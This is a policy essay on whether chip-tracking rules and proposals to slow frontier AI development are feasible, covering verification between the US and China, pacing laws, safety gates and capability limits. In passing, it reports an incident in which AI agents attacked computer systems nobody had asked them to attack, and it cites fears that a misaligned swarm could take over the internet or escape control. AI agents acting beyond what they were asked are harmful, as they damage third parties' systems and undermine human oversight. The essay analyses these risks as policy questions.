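In November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could comply. Foster recalled that when technical safeguards came up, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but "they never put anything in writing" (Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

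Foster's account is some evidence of technical feasibility, since Nvidia knows its own chips and had little reason to exaggerate its abilities to a supporter of regulation. But it is one side's memory of an unrecorded conversation, and it isn't clear what "this" covered. Meeting the bill's requirements could mean anything from allowing inspections to answering pings. Foster also did not ask why Nvidia wasn't using such tools voluntarily, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The answer might have shown whether the company was unable or unwilling. Foster now plans a stricter bill, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and a check of that licence before it could connect. This is a different mechanism, so Nvidia's reported remark wouldn't show that it is feasible.

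On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the export control bureau. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed when it launched the tool that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country chips were in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

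The decision bears on all three kinds of feasibility. More than 100,000 chips already use the tool, so Nvidia can evidently build and support some form of location check for willing customers. But the check needs to catch customers who have diverted chips, and Nvidia has not shown that the tool withstands attempts to deceive it. The organizational evidence is promising but limited. If the associations were right that there are tens of millions of chips and servers to track, 100,000 is at most about 1 per cent of them. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, so smugglers could use other kinds of front companies.

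Politically, the decision shows that Nvidia's reluctance could change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, cites a Bloomberg report that called it a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress the next day, which suggests that pressure helped. Nvidia could also drop a voluntary rule once the pressure ends, and a law would make that harder.

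Huang told senators on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In written testimony, he said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The company had not been willing to go that far a year earlier. Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone. This is a claim about organizational feasibility, and it is plausible because a chipmaker can notice that a chip has stopped reporting but can't raid a warehouse in another country.

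### The bill's status in December 2026

By December most of the political obstacles to the bill were gone. In July, lawmakers had moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. China's opposition did not make the measures infeasible, because Congress doesn't need China's consent to regulate American exports.

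Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that this was the last approval needed to add them to the defence bill, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December, the final text was still to come, and both chambers and the president would have to approve it. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now seems likely to become law in some form.

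Most of that likelihood comes from the defence bill. Members who dislike chip tracking would have to vote against the whole military package to stop it, so a large majority for the bill would not show that most members support the act. Passing the act also wouldn't guarantee that other countries cooperate. American officials generally need a host government's permission to inspect a site in another country, and some countries restrict sending data across their borders. The June text requires the Secretary to work out how the rules can apply in countries with such laws.

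### Who decides what is "feasible and appropriate"

If the act passes, the Commerce Secretary will decide much of what Congress has been arguing about. Under the June text, the Secretary must require "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. The text doesn't define "feasible", whereas the European Commission defined "technically feasible" in its guidelines on marking AI-generated content.

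The Secretary's duty applies only to the extent consistent with the recommendations in the Secretary's own report to Congress. The mechanisms recommended there must be cost-effective and good for American technological leadership, as well as technically feasible. The word "appropriate" gives the Secretary further discretion. A Secretary who disliked tracking for commercial or diplomatic reasons could therefore leave it out without claiming that it doesn't work.

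The version that the House committee passed in March gave the Secretary less freedom than the June text does. Rehman quotes the March version as requiring verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text refers to the Secretary's recommendations. Courts would probably not limit this freedom, because the June text applies procedures from existing export-control law that exempt most such decisions from ordinary judicial review.

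The Secretary has a year to issue the rule, but the rule can use only techniques that were feasible when the act became law. A tracking method that passed its first serious test three months later would apparently have to wait for the act's second stage, in which the Secretary has two years to assess improvements and may take up to two more to require them. If the act becomes law in December 2026, a better mechanism might not be compulsory until December 2030. Fixing the date protects companies from having to invent something new by a deadline, but it also gives them a small reason to delay finishing tests until after the act becomes law.

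The word "feasible" does not entirely excuse the Secretary from the requirements. Inspections are already feasible, so the Secretary could hardly say that no technique was available. To waive the requirements, the Secretary would have to find, among other things, that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, and send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days beforehand.

If the bill became law in December 2026, the report would be due in about July 2027 and the final rule in December 2027. BIS would probably do much of the work while still short of staff and slow to issue rules. If it ran out of time to evaluate tracking, the Secretary might settle for periodic inspections, which need more people than tracking does.

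## The dispute over whether AI development can be slowed

People who argue about whether slowing AI development is feasible often have different proposals in mind. They have no agreed text to consult, whereas both sides of the debate over the Chip Security Act can look up what it would require.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing" AI, or deliberately controlling how fast companies develop the most capable systems. A pause is the extreme case. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. It therefore stopped short of asking for a slowdown.

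Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably.

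People who signed the letter may want less than their critics suppose. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed it, as saying that most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Someone who argues that the world will never halt AI research has not addressed whether such a slowdown is feasible.

### The sceptic's argument

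A common case against slowing AI runs like this:

1. The United States and China will each hold back only if they can check that the other is holding back (a political claim).
2. Nobody can check (a technical claim).
3. No organization exists to do the checking (an organizational claim).
4. The two governments would not agree to a limit (a political claim).
5. Therefore slowing AI development is infeasible.

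It is plausible that the U.S. and Chinese governments would each need a way to verify the other's compliance before holding back AI development. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) treats this as the central problem of pacing. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that perfect verification is impossible but unnecessary, because cheating only has to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

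A simple model shows how much detection that takes. Suppose a state that cheats gains G if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does, and that the chance of being noticed is q. Cheating doesn't pay if:

q > G / (G + L)

If the loss from being caught is three times the gain from cheating undetected, a detection rate above 25 per cent is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, the rate must be above 90 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about how well the sensors work but disagree about whether verification is good enough, because one of them thinks a secret lead in AI would be worth far more than the other does.

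Whether anyone can check compliance with limits on AI development depends on the rule, the adversary and the date. Inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres now. Checking what the chips compute is harder, and Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not do it yet but could after five years of serious effort. The claim that nobody can check is therefore roughly right about detailed limits today, but may well be wrong about the early 2030s if governments fund the work.

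The sceptic's best reply is that verification may come too late. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. If that is even roughly right, a verification system that takes three years to build would not be ready until after the period that worries him most.

The lack of an international inspectorate for AI shows only that nobody could operate an agreement to slow AI development today. Anthropic has made a small start by working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and Amodei wants the law to require them everywhere. Wagman thinks they could provide part of the technical infrastructure for a treaty, but points out that they don't tell Washington what is happening in a Chinese laboratory.

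The claim that the two governments would not agree is a forecast, and its strength depends on why they would refuse. If the reason is that they can't check each other, this objection repeats the one about verification, and better verification would weaken both. If each would refuse even with perfect verification, because it expects to win the race, the claim is a separate objection and probably the strongest one in the argument. There is little direct evidence either way. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That shows the two governments can agree on something about AI, but a hotline doesn't require either to slow down.

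Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a verified agreement between the United States and China is unlikely soon. To conclude that slowing AI is infeasible, the sceptic has to add that slowing down alone would be pointless for a company or country because its rivals would overtake it. That is a claim about usefulness, and its truth depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how far ahead the company or country is.

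Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks the American lead is large enough that Congress and the administration might soon constrain AI with or without a deal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead. Both could be right, since a one-year lead would allow a delay of several months but not one of ten years.

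### From a buildable detector to a realistic treaty

Some supporters of a slowdown make the same mistake in the other direction:

1. Engineers can build the tools to verify limits on AI.
2. States will not accept limits that they cannot verify.
3. Therefore, once engineers have built the tools, a treaty is realistic.

Both premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a condition can be necessary for an agreement without being sufficient. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a counterexample. It opened for signature in 1996 with a plan for a worldwide monitoring network, which now has about 300 working stations and laboratories and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Doubts about verification were among the reasons the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The network has since resolved many of those doubts, but neither the United States nor China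 has ratified the treaty, and it is still not in force.

To repair the argument, its supporters need a reason to expect that the two governments will want limits, and some have offered one. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) combines several verification methods in a scenario that begins after a "warning shot", an alarming event that falls short of a catastrophe. In this scenario, the event creates the political will, and the verification tools let governments act on it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that efforts on the required scale have many precedents.

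This makes a treaty possible, but not necessarily likely. A warning shot could also make each government more determined to control the technology before the other does. The repaired argument is still a good reason to develop verification early, because governments that suddenly want an agreement will have little time to wait for engineers to build it.

To make agreement easier, Wagman proposes that the two governments choose warning signs in advance, such as sharp growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and agree to slow particular kinds of work when the signs appear. This should help politically, because neither government has to accept any restraint today, as it would under a permanent speed limit. But it is harder technically, because although inspectors can see from outside that a data centre uses a lot of power, they would need access to a laboratory's internal work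 to measure how much of its research AI is doing.

### Four proposals called a slowdown

People use "slowing AI" to describe at least four proposals: a delay by one company, an agreement among companies, a national law, and, most demanding of all, an agreement between the United States and China.

A company can delay its own work without anyone else's consent. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. This is some evidence against the claim that investors would never tolerate a delay, though they may have thought this one would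 cost little.

An agreement among companies may break antitrust law, because competitors would be jointly deciding to offer less. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement. In its report on the suit, the Associated Press noted that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

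The suit gives companies' lawyers a reason for caution, which alone may be enough to prevent some agreements, even though it is only an allegation and doesn't show that an agreement would be illegal. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Congress or the regulators could remove much of this obstacle, so it is a soft constraint.

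The government brought the companies together that same month, but for a different purpose. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was therefore willing to support common safety practices while pushing back against a slower pace. The accord is good evidence that rival companies can agree on audits, but weak evidence that they can agree on speed, which would require them to give up more. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

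A national law would avoid most of the antitrust problem and would bind companies that did not want to take part. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The new majorities will change which bills reach a vote, but a pacing law would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has just told the industry to press ahead.

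The usual objection to a national law is that China would benefit. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat, because Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models and may steal American research. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, since China's own researchers would keep working.

Leicht's worry about national law is almost the opposite of the sceptic's. He expects the speed of AI progress to frighten politicians into demanding a slowdown, whether or not anyone has designed a good one. Without a careful mechanism to adopt, they may shut down a laboratory or ban new models. On this view, a slowdown could become politically feasible before it is technically feasible.

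### Three ways to slow down, and what obstructs each

Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that most ways of doing it face constraints that make them "almost unworkable today". He distinguishes three kinds of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources going into AI development, safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before continuing, and speed limits cap progress over a given time. He thinks lasting pacing would use all three in sequence.

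The most detailed input limit comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Lifland belongs to. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check these disclosures. Companies would then move computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, that research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. This should be easier for companies to accept than switching chips off, because they could still earn money from them.

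Leicht thinks such limits are easy to game. The boundary between the categories is one likely weakness. If a company's own AI agents spend a week designing a better training method, the chips are running a finished model, just as they do for customers, and a detector that can tell training from inference would classify both uses as inference. An auditor would have to know who was using the model and for what, and even then an experiment may improve both safety and capability. Auditors with access to a company's records might catch most of the cheating within one country, but the problem is much harder between rival states.

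To pass a safety gate, a developer would usually present a "safety case", an argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve, so dangerous models could receive official approval. The missing theory is a technical obstacle, and whether auditors would resist the pressure is an organizational question.

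Westover also thinks that gates act too late, and compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A gate that controls only the release of models does nothing to prevent the theft of a company's research before release. Amodei's version partly addresses this problem because it would let the government block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Lifland supports giving the government that power but expects its decisions to be contested because no one can assess the risks well.

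Amodei proposes limiting the speed of AI development with a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Measuring the wait is easier than deciding which models are "significantly" more capable, and a developer could release many small improvements, none of which triggered the rule.

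OpenAI's leaders made a proposal that combines a speed limit with a gate. Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually came next at each of *N* points in a text, then:

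perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that falls fairly smoothly as pretraining improves, so laboratories could set a limit before they reach it.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

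Kaplan's objections are mostly technical. He doubts that the measure would work, especially against a developer that wants to evade it. His point about reinforcement learning is more serious, because even laboratories that honestly obeyed the limit could build more dangerous models if the danger didn't show up in perplexity. A limit on capabilities may still be feasible, since a set of several tests might work better than one number. Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he supported his argument with data that Anthropic did not have to publish. The exchange is also modest evidence about political feasibility, since two rivals were publicly discussing how to measure a limit that both might accept.

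### How much time each measure would buy

A measure can be feasible and still achieve very little. The AI Futures Project has estimated how far several of these measures would postpone particular milestones:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
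| The same 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| The same 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | An "intelligence explosion" | About a year |

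Anthropic's delay of at least 42 days would therefore postpone dangerous capabilities by about 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the delay, presumably mainly because research continues during the delay and the company can start the later run with better methods. A waiting period achieves more because it applies again with each new model.

These figures are rough. Those for the delay and the waiting periods are medians, and Lifland says those for the longer wait are highly uncertain. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The forecasters want a much larger slowdown than Anthropic does, so they have some reason to find its measures inadequate, although they praise the 14-day wait as useful practice. The estimate also covers only lost time. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to improve security and alignment. Such work could be valuable even if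 dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

Among these proposals, the measures that companies can adopt most easily mostly have the smallest effects. Anthropic's delay needed one company's consent and gains a few days. The 15 per cent cap would need a law or an industry agreement, as well as auditors who can tell one use of computing from another. Larsen and Dean still think the year it might gain would probably not be enough, and they would use that year to put a more durable system in place. A supporter who cites Anthropic's delay as proof that slowing AI is feasible is right about delays of that kind, but the delay is very little evidence that the cap is feasible.

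### Amodei on whether slowing is possible

Amodei's statements changed during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and that if democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue. He allowed that democracies could slow down slightly if they denied their rivals advanced chips.

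In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for compulsory testing and government power to block dangerous models. He expected that more aggressive measures might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", but warned against adopting them before the evidence justified it. He called for a slowdown three months later.

Amodei's explanation in September was mostly about what a slowdown would achieve. He wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he wrote, the models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so extra time had become valuable. The recent acceleration and the incident with the agents had also made it urgent. The main change was that Amodei wanted a slowdown more, which made his company more likely to attempt one. His reasons don't show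 that China had become more likely to cooperate or that verification had become easier.

In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was still "both infeasible and undesirable". His three reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. All three are reasons not to want a pause. The first comes closest to a claim about feasibility, since it assumes that authoritarian states would not pause too, but it mainly describes what would go wrong if only the democracies stopped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well instead of arguing for it.

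Whether a pause is feasible also depends on who would pause. Amodei says that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". So he thinks a pause by Anthropic is feasible, and he must mean that a pause by everybody is not. As the head of one company, he can only forecast what everybody else would do. His forecast deserves attention because he knows the industry well, but Karpf points out that his company is also winning the race. Readers may reasonably ask whether he is predicting that others would refuse a pause or explaining why he would rather not have one.

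Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause could begin without China's agreement, so a refusal by China would not make it infeasible, but a refusal by the US government might.

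The underlying disagreement is about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. A national law might be enough if Amodei is right, because the American lead could cover much of the delay. If Lifland is right, the slowdown would outlast any lead, and its success would probably depend on an agreement with China.
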